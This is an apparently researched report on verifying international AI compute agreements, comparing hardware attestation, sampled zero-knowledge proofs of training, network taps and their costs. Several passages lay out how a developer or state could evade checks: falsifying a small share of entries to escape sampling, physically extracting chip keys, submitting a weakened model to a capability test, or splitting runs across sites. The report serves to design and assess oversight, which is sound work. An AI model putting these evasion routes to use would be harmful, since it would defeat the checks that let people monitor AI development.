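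According to Baker and colleagues, hardware attestation still needs openly published, thoroughly vetted designs for secure startup, confidential computing and protection against tampering, and leading chip makers have to adopt them. Inspectors also need a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches the published design, because a manufacturer could publish a sound design and build a different one.

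### What the verifier has to believe

Attestation can cover every step of a run, whereas cryptographic proofs are practical only for a sample. In return, the verifier must trust the company that made the hardware. This suits a bank that rents GPUs, since the bank probably trusts Nvidia and worries mainly about the cloud company. In an international agreement, however, the prover may own the machines and have legal power over the company that made them.

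Nvidia controls the root certificate, the revocation service and the list of expected hashes. If Nvidia certified a fake chip or signed malicious firmware, whether by choice or under government orders, every check would still pass. A rival state would have to trust that Nvidia had done neither. If a state trained on domestically made chips, the inspectors checking it would have to trust its manufacturer in the same way.

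The verifier must also trust firmware that it mostly cannot read. Gu and colleagues could not determine with certainty which of two security processors in the GPU produces the attestation report. The verifier must trust Intel's or AMD's processor too, because anyone who breaks into the virtual machine also controls the GPU. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in both companies' protections. Updates can fix them, but an inspector could not tell from a signature made before the fix whether the prover had exploited a flaw.

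Servers with several GPUs add another dependency. Yin and Wang point out that on the B300, software run by the server's owner sets up the routes between GPUs, and the attestation report does not cover that software or the routes.

The hardest assumption for rival states to accept may be that the chip can resist physical attack. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's security guarantees exclude sophisticated attacks such as opening the chip's package to probe its internal connections. Such an attack would probably destroy the chip, which might deter a cloud company, but a state with thousands of chips could lose many in failed attempts and keep trying. Each stolen key would let it sign false reports for only one GPU, so faking a whole cluster would take many successful attacks. Guards, cameras and sealed servers would make those attacks harder but would require a permanent inspection presence.

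Inspectors could also rerun a few hundred randomly chosen steps on machines they trust. This would probably expose a prover that had falsified 1% or more of the run, regardless of what the chips had signed.

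## Could a whole frontier run be proved for a few percent of its cost?

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated that their design for proving frontier runs would add 2–10% to the cost of a run like Llama 3.1 405B. The estimate is low because the developer would prove only small samples of the run, and only when the verifier asks. Nobody has built the system, and a thorough set of proofs could push the added cost well above 10%.

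### Committing first, proving later

Before training, the developer publishes a single fingerprint of its training specification, dataset and starting weights. The verifier then picks random texts from the dataset, and the developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the specification. The developer could not have known which texts would be picked, so this first proof ties the declared procedure to a real computation.

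During the run, the developer hashes six arrays per layer at every step and links the hashes into a chain. A separate device hashes the traffic between servers. The verifier commits to a secret random seed before the run and reveals it only after signing the end of the chain. The seed determines which steps, layers and entries the developer must prove, so neither side can adjust the sample after seeing the record.

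To answer a challenge, the developer loads the stored weights, repeats the step on its GPUs and passes the results to a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which runs a program and proves that it ran correctly. Here the program is a public checker that confirms the supplied values match the hashes from the run and recomputes the sampled entries from their inputs. The proof is about 200 kilobytes and hides the values and the model's design.

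### Proving floating-point arithmetic

Provers like Sable require an integer version of the model. This design instead describes each floating-point operation as a set of whole-number equations, called constraints, so it can prove the 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic that the GPUs performed.

A floating-point number is a whole number multiplied by a power of two. In the 16-bit format BF16, 1.5 is 192 × 2^-7 and 2.5 is 160 × 2^-6. To multiply them, the circuit multiplies 192 by 160 and adds the exponents, which gives 30,720 × 2^-13, or 3.75. This product fits into a 32-bit number without rounding. Adding it to a running total is harder, because the circuit has to line up the exponents, add the numbers and round the result. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate 30–50 constraints for the multiplication and 40–60 for the addition, or about 90 together. Doing both with the zkVM's ordinary instructions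 would take about 1,000 cycles.

Other circuits handle square roots, divisions, exponentials and logarithms with 200–250 constraints each. Activation functions use a lookup table, since a 16-bit input has only 65,536 possible values. The backward pass and the optimizer use the same circuits.

Even at 90 constraints per operation, proving everything would take far too long. Computing the queries for 2,048 tokens in one layer of Llama 3.1 405B produces 33.5 million entries, each a sum of 16,384 products. Checking every entry would take 5×10^13 constraints. But the GPU can compute the whole result outside the proof, where it adds no constraints. The zkVM then recomputes only 4,605 random entries, which takes about 7 billion constraints, 7,300 times fewer. Freivalds' check would need even fewer constraints, but rounding would make it reject correct results.

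The figure of 90 may not fit real chips. It is based on a chip that adds one product at a time and rounds by the standard rule. Cankaya's emulator showed that an A100 adds products in groups instead, so a circuit built on the standard rule would reject genuine A100 results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that each type of GPU needs its own hand-built circuit, and give a range of 50–150 constraints.

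### Why 4,605 entries?

If 1% of the entries in a result are wrong, a check of 4,605 random entries misses the error only if all of those entries are correct. The chance of that is 0.99^4605, or about 8×10^-21. A miss is much more likely when a smaller share of the entries is wrong.

| Share of entries that are wrong | Chance that 4,605 samples miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8×10^-21 |
| 0.1% | 1% |
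| 0.01% | 63% |
| One entry in 33.5 million | 99.99% |

Errors in a small fraction of a matrix can still involve a lot of weights. Llama's largest weight matrices within a layer have 872 million entries each, so a developer could falsify the gradients of 87,000 weights in one of them and escape detection 63% of the time. Restoring the 10^-20 guarantee for errors in 0.1% of entries would take 46,052 samples and ten times as much proving.

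A wrong entry does not become easier to find as it affects later layers, because every later value is computed correctly from its inputs. Sable avoids this problem by encoding the data, but here the developer hashes the raw values.

The guarantee is also weaker for attention. GPUs compute attention in one fused operation without storing the intermediate values, so checking each output entry takes much more work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore sample only 500 entries. If 1% of the entries were wrong, the sample would miss all of them about 0.7% of the time.

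These odds apply only if the verifier has picked a false step. If 1% of the steps are false and the verifier samples 1,000 steps, the chance that it picks no false ones is about 4×10^-5, which is low but a far weaker guarantee than 10^-20.

### Network records as evidence

The developer produces all the hashes of the model's internal values, so it could invent a consistent record of a computation that its cluster never ran. The device on the network provides independent evidence. When a sampled value has traveled between servers, the proof must show that it appears in both the developer's record and the network record. The device also counts exchanges between servers, which would reveal extra training steps.

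In the stronger version, the device is a network tap that the verifier owns. A version that is easier to deploy uses the developer's programmable network cards to hash the traffic and sign the results, but the verifier then has to trust the cards' manufacturer, as with attestation.

Nobody has yet worked out how to match the two records reliably. Nvidia's communication library has no stable, documented layout for the bytes it sends, and the messages often contain partial sums instead of finished arrays. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest modifying the library, adding a layer of software that passes data to the device in a standard format, or persuading Nvidia to support verification directly.

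*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that taps between the chips in a data center would cost 0.2–1.5% as much as the data center. The lowest figure assumes that the taps process about 0.01% of the traffic, chosen at random, whereas the June design hashes all the traffic between servers. Cankaya uses the example of a $12 million unit with 256 GPUs and 256 links to other units, and prices a reprogrammable chip at $5,000 and an optical transceiver at $450. At those prices, hashing the traffic on every link would cost $435,000 if each chip could serve four links and $1.4 million if each served one. That is 4–12% of the unit's price. The equipment would last for many runs, but the 2–10% estimate does not include it.

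Recording traffic at the edge of a data center is much cheaper, at less than 0.01% of the facility's cost by Cankaya's estimate. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that hashes everything entering or leaving. It overwrites parts of the network messages that could carry hidden data, using random numbers that the developer and verifier both help generate. Optical splitters let the developer see every hash that goes to the verifier, so the two don't have to agree on a processor they both trust. This record would make it harder to get the results of secret work out of the building, though it does not show what the chips computed internally.

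Optical taps cannot record traffic on the copper cables within a server or rack. Some Nvidia racks connect 72 GPUs this way. Google can link more than 9,000 chips in one pod, and Cankaya notes that a frontier training run could finish inside a single pod, with no traffic crossing a tap between pods. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that trusted hardware inside the GPUs might eventually hash this traffic, but the verifier would then have to trust the chip maker again.

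Taps and confidential computing can also conflict. If a chip encrypts its traffic with keys that even the data center's owner cannot retrieve, neither side can later decrypt the messages the tap recorded. An agreement that relied on both methods would need special arrangements for the encrypted links.

### What the proofs would cost

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give the costs of four kinds of challenge, assuming a proving speed of a million constraints per second per GPU, which they say may be optimistic.

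| Challenge | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost of one | Number in the suggested mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 |
| Forward or backward pass through one layer | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 |
| Forward or backward pass through six layers | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 |
| A full step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 |

The whole mix would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. It would almost certainly catch a developer who falsified most of the operations in 1% of the steps. But if the developer falsified only one of the roughly 2,600 matrix products in each of those steps, the mix would catch them only about 17% of the time.

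More thorough checking is much more expensive. Proving 500 to 1,000 full steps would cost $7–14 million, which alone could exceed the 2–10% estimate.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also base the full-step price on an unrealistically small step of 2,048 tokens, whereas most of Llama's steps had about 16 million. The difference matters most for the weight gradients, because each entry is a sum over all the tokens in the batch. Checking the same number of entries for a full batch would take over 200 times as many constraints and cost roughly $3 million per step. Sampling parts of each sum could avoid most of this increase, but the published estimate does not include such sampling.

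Enforcing a limit on training compute could be far cheaper, at an estimated $15,000–25,000, because exceeding the declared compute leaves traces that are easy to check. A wider model has weight matrices of the wrong shape, so its hashes do not fit the specification. Extra layers break the chain of hashes from one layer to the next. If a developer trains on twice as much data as it declared, half the training steps use text from outside the committed dataset, and seven random checks would detect this 99% of the time.

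However, these checks would not detect computing done before the declared run, because the main protocol does not prove where the starting weights came from. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave that problem to a later version. The agreed random seed that Scher and Thiergart suggested would help solve it.

### How firm is the 2–10%?

The next table compares the published estimate with less favorable assumptions, mostly from the calculations in earlier sections.

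| Item | Published estimate | Less favorable case |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable arithmetic | 1.6–8.2% | 18%, if splitting matrices among chips adds another 10% |
| Hashing | 0.5–1.5% | 4%, if hashing does not overlap with training |
| Storage and recomputation | Under 0.1% | About 2%, to keep the whole run open to checks |
| Proofs | 0.33% | 14%, for 1,000 full steps at the published price |
| Total | 2–10% | About 38% |

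Only the cost of repeatable arithmetic was measured in actual training. That measurement used a 7-billion-parameter model, and the cost could well be lower for Llama 3.1 405B. A total of a few percent is therefore plausible for light checking, but not for hundreds of full-step proofs.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their overhead as about 100,000 times lower than the estimate by Baker and colleagues, but the older estimate is for proving a whole computation, while the new figure mainly covers preparing a run so that the developer can prove parts of it later. The older estimate also contains an error in counting tokens.

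### Has anyone proved backpropagation?

In one passage, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the backward pass) for a model with at least a million parameters. Taken literally, this is wrong, because Sun and colleagues' zkDL and another system, Kaizen, have each proved full training steps for a network with 10 million parameters. VeriLoRA's proofs cover backward passes through models with up to 13 billion parameters, although the training changed only small adapters.

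A more detailed passage in the same paper makes the narrower claim that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. This is consistent with the earlier results, because those systems used whole-number versions of their models.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set a milestone of producing a proof for a transformer with at least a million parameters, with gradients that match the GPU's in every bit. They consider this the riskiest part of the project and say they would have to redesign the protocol if it turned out to be impossible. Success would still leave a large gap, since Llama 3.1 405B has 405,000 times as many parameters as a million-parameter model.

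### The path to a prototype

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029 if work began when they published. Of the 13 open problems they list, the most urgent are proving backpropagation, matching the network record to the developer's record, and making the attention backward pass repeatable with less than 5% overhead on long texts. They say the schedule depends on coordinated progress by specialists in cryptography, hardware and machine learning.

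That schedule is for pretraining dense models, but frontier developers increasingly use mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning. A mixture of experts routes each token to particular experts during the run, so the developer would also have to commit to those routing choices and prove them. For reinforcement learning, the proof would also have to cover the text the model generates and the rewards it receives. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with rewards that follow fixed rules, such as whether code passes a test. Training spread over several data centers would need a further extension.

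The proof software is also a risk, because a flawed circuit could accept a false computation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security tools for zero-knowledge proofs, reports that nobody has formally verified a zkVM from end to end. Most of the specialized circuits added to zkVMs also lack formal verification, and the June design depends on eight such circuits.

Later work supports parts of the approach. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a prototype, for models with up to 70 billion parameters, that commits to a computation and then proves randomly chosen layers. But the prototype proves inference rather than training, does not hide the model, and was tested with setup parameters that would not be secure in real use.

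One of the June proposal's three authors has since received a grant to develop the theory further, starting with limits on pretraining compute. The application, Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), says the most likely failure is that no protocol turns out to be both secure and affordable.

MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies on network taps and random sampling, but its main plan is to rerun the sampled work on isolated machines. It keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback "if and when they mature". That order makes sense for now, because checking a full 16-million-token step by rerunning it costs about $67 in chip time. Proofs cost much more, but they become worth it when the developer refuses to let its weights and data onto a machine the verifier trusts.

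## How much overhead could an international agreement bear?

Some researchers expect states and companies to accept verification that costs less than 10%, though neither of the two proposals containing such a figure includes a derivation. The figure also means little unless we know what it is a percentage of and who would pay.

### Who pays for what

| Budget | Example for a run like Llama 3.1 405B | Who would probably pay |
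|---|---|---|
| Slowdown of the run | 2–10% | The developer |
| Computing for the verifier | A trusted cluster of 128 H100s, about $3.8 million at $30,000 per chip | The inspectorate, and so its member states |
| Capital cost | Network devices for 0.2–12% of the price of the hardware, or $490 million to replace 16,384 chips | The data center's owner |
| Staff and inspection | Guards, cameras and inspectors at every monitored site | The member states |
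| Delay before a verdict | About four days to move and repeat 300 sampled steps | The developer, if it has to wait before using the model |
| Exposure of secrets | Weights and data on a machine the developer does not fully control | The developer and its government |

Some of the measures that add this overhead would also benefit developers. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that verifiable inference protects a company against insiders who tamper with its models. Baker and colleagues note that the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to over a dozen countries. If inspectors could verify how buyers use the chips, some of those sales could resume.

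Staff costs depend more on the number of sites than on the amount of computing. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could spread a secret run over many sites of about 5,000 chips each. A country with 1.64 million chips could split them among 328 such sites. MIRI's working paper calls for continuous monitoring of who enters and leaves each data center, of the cabling of the verifier's devices, and of suspicious radio or acoustic signals. This monitoring would be manageable at a few giant data centers but much harder at hundreds of small ones.

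### The published limits

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that the overhead of verification must be "economically rational" for the developer, which they take to mean a single-digit percentage of the cost of the training run rather than a doubling of it. They do not explain why 9% would be rational but 20% would not.

MIRI's limit refers to the price of the monitored hardware. According to the working paper, political and commercial acceptance will probably depend on a cost below 10%, and ideally below 1%, but it gives no argument for these figures either. It adds that paying huge costs would be sensible to avoid a catastrophe such as losing control of AI. The 10% is therefore a guess about what people will accept, and is little guide to what safety is worth.

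Other studies focus on whether verification can work at all. Baker and colleagues describe six layers: security features in chips, network taps, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, but expect that developers could circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The layers based on people need the least preparation.

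In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and little loss of efficiency when developers split training across sites. One of their schemes requires special-purpose hardware in data centers and a separate data center that all parties have checked.

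Scher and Thiergart are hopeful too, if governments are strongly committed. They argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. For instance, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while chips that securely report their own location would take longer to develop. Relying on physical access saves development time but requires more staff and reduces secrecy.

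### Turning a percentage into days

One way to judge an overhead is to ask how far it sets a developer back. Suppose that the computing used for the largest runs grows by a factor of g each year. A developer that needs 1 + s times as much computing for the same run falls behind by

ln(1 + s) / ln(g) years

Epoch AI estimates that g is five, based on the growth in training compute for frontier language models since 2020. The table also shows a rate of 2.5, in case growth slows.

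| Overhead | Lag at fivefold growth | Lag at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 4 days |
| 10% | 22 days | 38 days |
| 38%, the less favorable estimate for the June 2026 design | 73 days | 128 days |
| Proof of the whole run, at 100 times its computing | 2.9 years | 5 years |

A developer with a constant 10% overhead stays 22 days behind where it would have been, and the lag does not grow over time. If every developer has the same overhead, it does not put any of them behind the others. The lag in capabilities is probably shorter than the table suggests, because better algorithms also improve models and verification does not slow all the research that produces those algorithms.

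### Developers have offered longer delays

By this measure, some developers are already willing to accept an overhead of more than 10%. Parekh reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. At fivefold growth, a six-week lag corresponds to an overhead of about 20%. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and its chief executive wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Repeating 300 sampled steps would take well under 14 days. These examples are only weak evidence of what a state would accept under a binding agreement, because a company can end a delay it chose for itself.

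These delays are part of a wider debate on slowing, or pacing, AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools for pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, then called for slower gains in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes legislation that includes audits, evaluators working inside companies, and speed limits on AI that improves AI. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

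OpenAI's leaders want limits based on capability. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity as the shared measure. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, a week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. According to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026), Altman and Brockman's essay names no outside verifier, and OpenAI measures perplexity on its own private code.

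Proving a perplexity score for a 405-billion-parameter model on a million tokens would cost only about $140. Both sides would need a shared test text that the model had not seen in training. But a developer trying to stay under a capability limit could submit a deliberately weakened copy of its model, so the verifier would also have to confirm that the tested model came from the training run and matches the model in use.

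The measure also misses training after pretraining. Anthropic cofounder Jared Kaplan replied to OpenAI that a cap on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief reports his example that GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining score but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

Anthropic says provable inference could be one of the tools for verifying compliance with pacing requirements. It would help show that the deployed model is the one that was tested, but it would not show whether a developer had kept to a limit on training.

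### What states pay to verify other agreements

The budgets for nuclear and chemical inspections offer a second way to judge the cost. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for declared nuclear material, inspects sites and takes environmental samples. In the early 2020s, its regular budget for nuclear verification was roughly €150 million a year. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects declared chemical facilities, had a total budget of roughly €70–85 million.

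A small percentage of AI spending can easily exceed these amounts. At the $12 million that Cankaya assumes for a unit of 256 GPUs, a data center with 1.5 million GPUs would cost about $70 billion. One percent of that is $700 million, around four times the IAEA's yearly verification budget. Taps that hash all the traffic between units would cost $2.5 billion to $8 billion, while sampling taps would cost $140 million, or 0.2% of the data center's cost. Data-center owners would spread this cost over several years, but governments have not regularly paid for inspection on this scale in recent years. If the verifier has to own the equipment, someone will need to decide who buys it.

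The inspectorate's own computing is cheap by comparison. Even 100 audits a year, each repeating 299 steps of a Llama-sized run, would cost $2 million in chip time.

Agency budgets leave out what governments and plant operators spend on compliance, including staff time and interrupted work. Slowing a training run imposes the same kind of cost on an AI developer. Agency budgets are therefore a fair comparison for the inspectorate's costs but a poor one for the developer's.

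### Case one: a cap on training compute

If an agreement forbids training runs above a certain number of operations, the inspectorate has to check the model size, amount of data, number of steps and starting weights for each large declared run. It also has to look for undeclared runs.

In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer commits to the cap before training. Each proof of a training step includes a running total of operations and shows that the total is still below the cap. Small violations take more checks to find. The inspectorate would need 49 checks for a 99% chance of exposing a developer that trains on 10% more data than it declared, and seven if the developer trains on twice as much as it declared. It would draw its samples throughout the run.

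The proofs for a cap cost only $15,000–25,000 per run, and repeating 299 steps costs about the same. Nearly all of the 2–10% overhead therefore comes from preparing the run. A developer whose training is already repeatable would need to add only the hashing, which has an overhead of 0.5–4%.

Inspectors could search for undeclared runs with Shavit's method of sampling chips, which required 242 inspections a month in the earlier example. The method takes little computing, but inspectors need access to every site, and somebody has to install the fingerprinting on every chip.

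The cap would also have to cover reinforcement learning, or developers could shift their computing to it. Making text generation repeatable could then slow a run by about 17%, though recording batch sizes might avoid most of that slowdown.

False alarms could be a bigger problem than the computation that verification requires. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite studies that imply 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors in a run of this size, far more than the six that Meta reported. If each error spoiled one step, a sample of 299 steps would include at least one spoiled step in 3–24% of honest runs. At 24%, an inspectorate that audited 20 honest runs a year would have to resolve about five failed audits. MIRI recommends agreeing in advance on a procedure for distinguishing technical errors from cheating.

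### Case two: a rule on which models may run

Under this rule, the inspectorate approves a model after testing it, then must check that a company runs only approved models. MIRI's version also covers use inside the company, which would require logs of internal work as well as customers' requests. The checks must continue for as long as the company operates the models.

Detecting routine use of an unapproved model can take relatively few checks. If one request in 1,000 goes to such a model, about 3,000 random checks a day give a 95% chance of catching it that day. For a model like Qwen2.5-32B with 4,096 tokens per request, even cryptographic proofs of 3,000 requests would cost only about $130 a day. Proofs for a 405-billion-parameter model would cost about 12 times as much if proving time rose in proportion to model size.

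The total overhead depends on how the company serves its models. If the inspectorate can hold the weights on a trusted machine, it can compare replies generated with random seeds or replay them exactly. Checking even one request in 100 this way adds less than 1% to the computing. Storing a year of outgoing messages costs less than 1% of the data center's price. Attestation lets the weights stay with the company, but it reduces throughput by roughly 1–9% on well-tuned systems and requires the verifier to trust the chip maker.

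Proofs avoid both conditions, but the provider has to serve every reply with an integer model, which took 72% longer in Solberg's test. That overhead is far above any published limit. Faster integer serving would reduce it, but more efficient proofs would not.

MIRI considers the hardest violation to detect to be the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. The fingerprint of the weights would still match the approved model's, so inspectors would also have to examine what the model was asked to do.

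### Case three: a pause on large training runs

A pause is the most demanding case because the inspectorate has to show that something is not happening. It must continuously account for all large collections of chips, including those that serve customers.

Scher and Thiergart favor limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips, which they think is possible with minor changes to existing technology and without access to the code. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is more doubtful, arguing that training would hardly slow without three further measures: reliable evidence of what chips are computing and storing, frequent wiping of their memory, and very accurate recomputation of their outputs. None of these is obviously feasible at short notice.

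Accounting for computing also leaves a margin of error. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their workloads and disclose how much computing goes into improving capabilities. Dean and Larsen say that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, the equivalent of 90,000 H100s could go unaccounted for in a data center with the capacity of 1.5 million. At the efficiency of Meta's cluster, that is enough for a Llama-sized run every 12 days, or a run the size of Grok 4's in just over five months. A pause would therefore need a smaller error or an additional barrier, such as the bandwidth limits.

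The known costs come to roughly 1–14% of the hardware's price. Taps account for 0.2–12%, depending on how much traffic they process. The chips needed to regenerate one reply in 100 add about 1%, and storing logs adds at most another 1%. Nobody has a reliable price for frequent memory wipes or for the guards.

Even the high figure is small compared with the burden of the pause itself. In an example by Dean and Larsen, pacing cuts the share of computing that a company uses to improve capabilities from 66% to 20%. If the agreement is meant to slow training, a check that makes permitted training 10% slower doesn't work against that aim.

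### Would states pay more, or refuse?

States might accept an overhead as large as 38% after an AI disaster or a near miss. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks as shocks that led rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. States would probably weigh the overhead against the danger of an unverified agreement, in which one side slows down and the other does not.

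Before such a shock, visible overhead gives companies and ministries a reason to object, since countries outside the agreement would avoid the slowdown. Lifland and colleagues partly answer this objection for the United States. They argue that slowing AI development at home would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to copy or steal. The argument is weaker for a country whose models rivals don't copy or steal.

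Overhead discourages states from joining an agreement more than it encourages them to cheat secretly. Avoiding a 10% slowdown on a $100 million run saves about $10 million. With a 95% chance of detection, an extra penalty of about $10.5 million would cancel the expected gain, even if the cheater kept the savings. A state tempted to cheat would be seeking a strategic advantage worth far more than $10 million, so reducing the overhead from 10% to 1% would hardly change its decision.

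States may refuse verification more often because it could expose secrets than because of its overhead. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements, since militaries and intelligence agencies will use the same kinds of chips and models. A state could accept a 10% slowdown and still reject a $20,000 audit that requires it to put its best model on a machine that a rival helped build.
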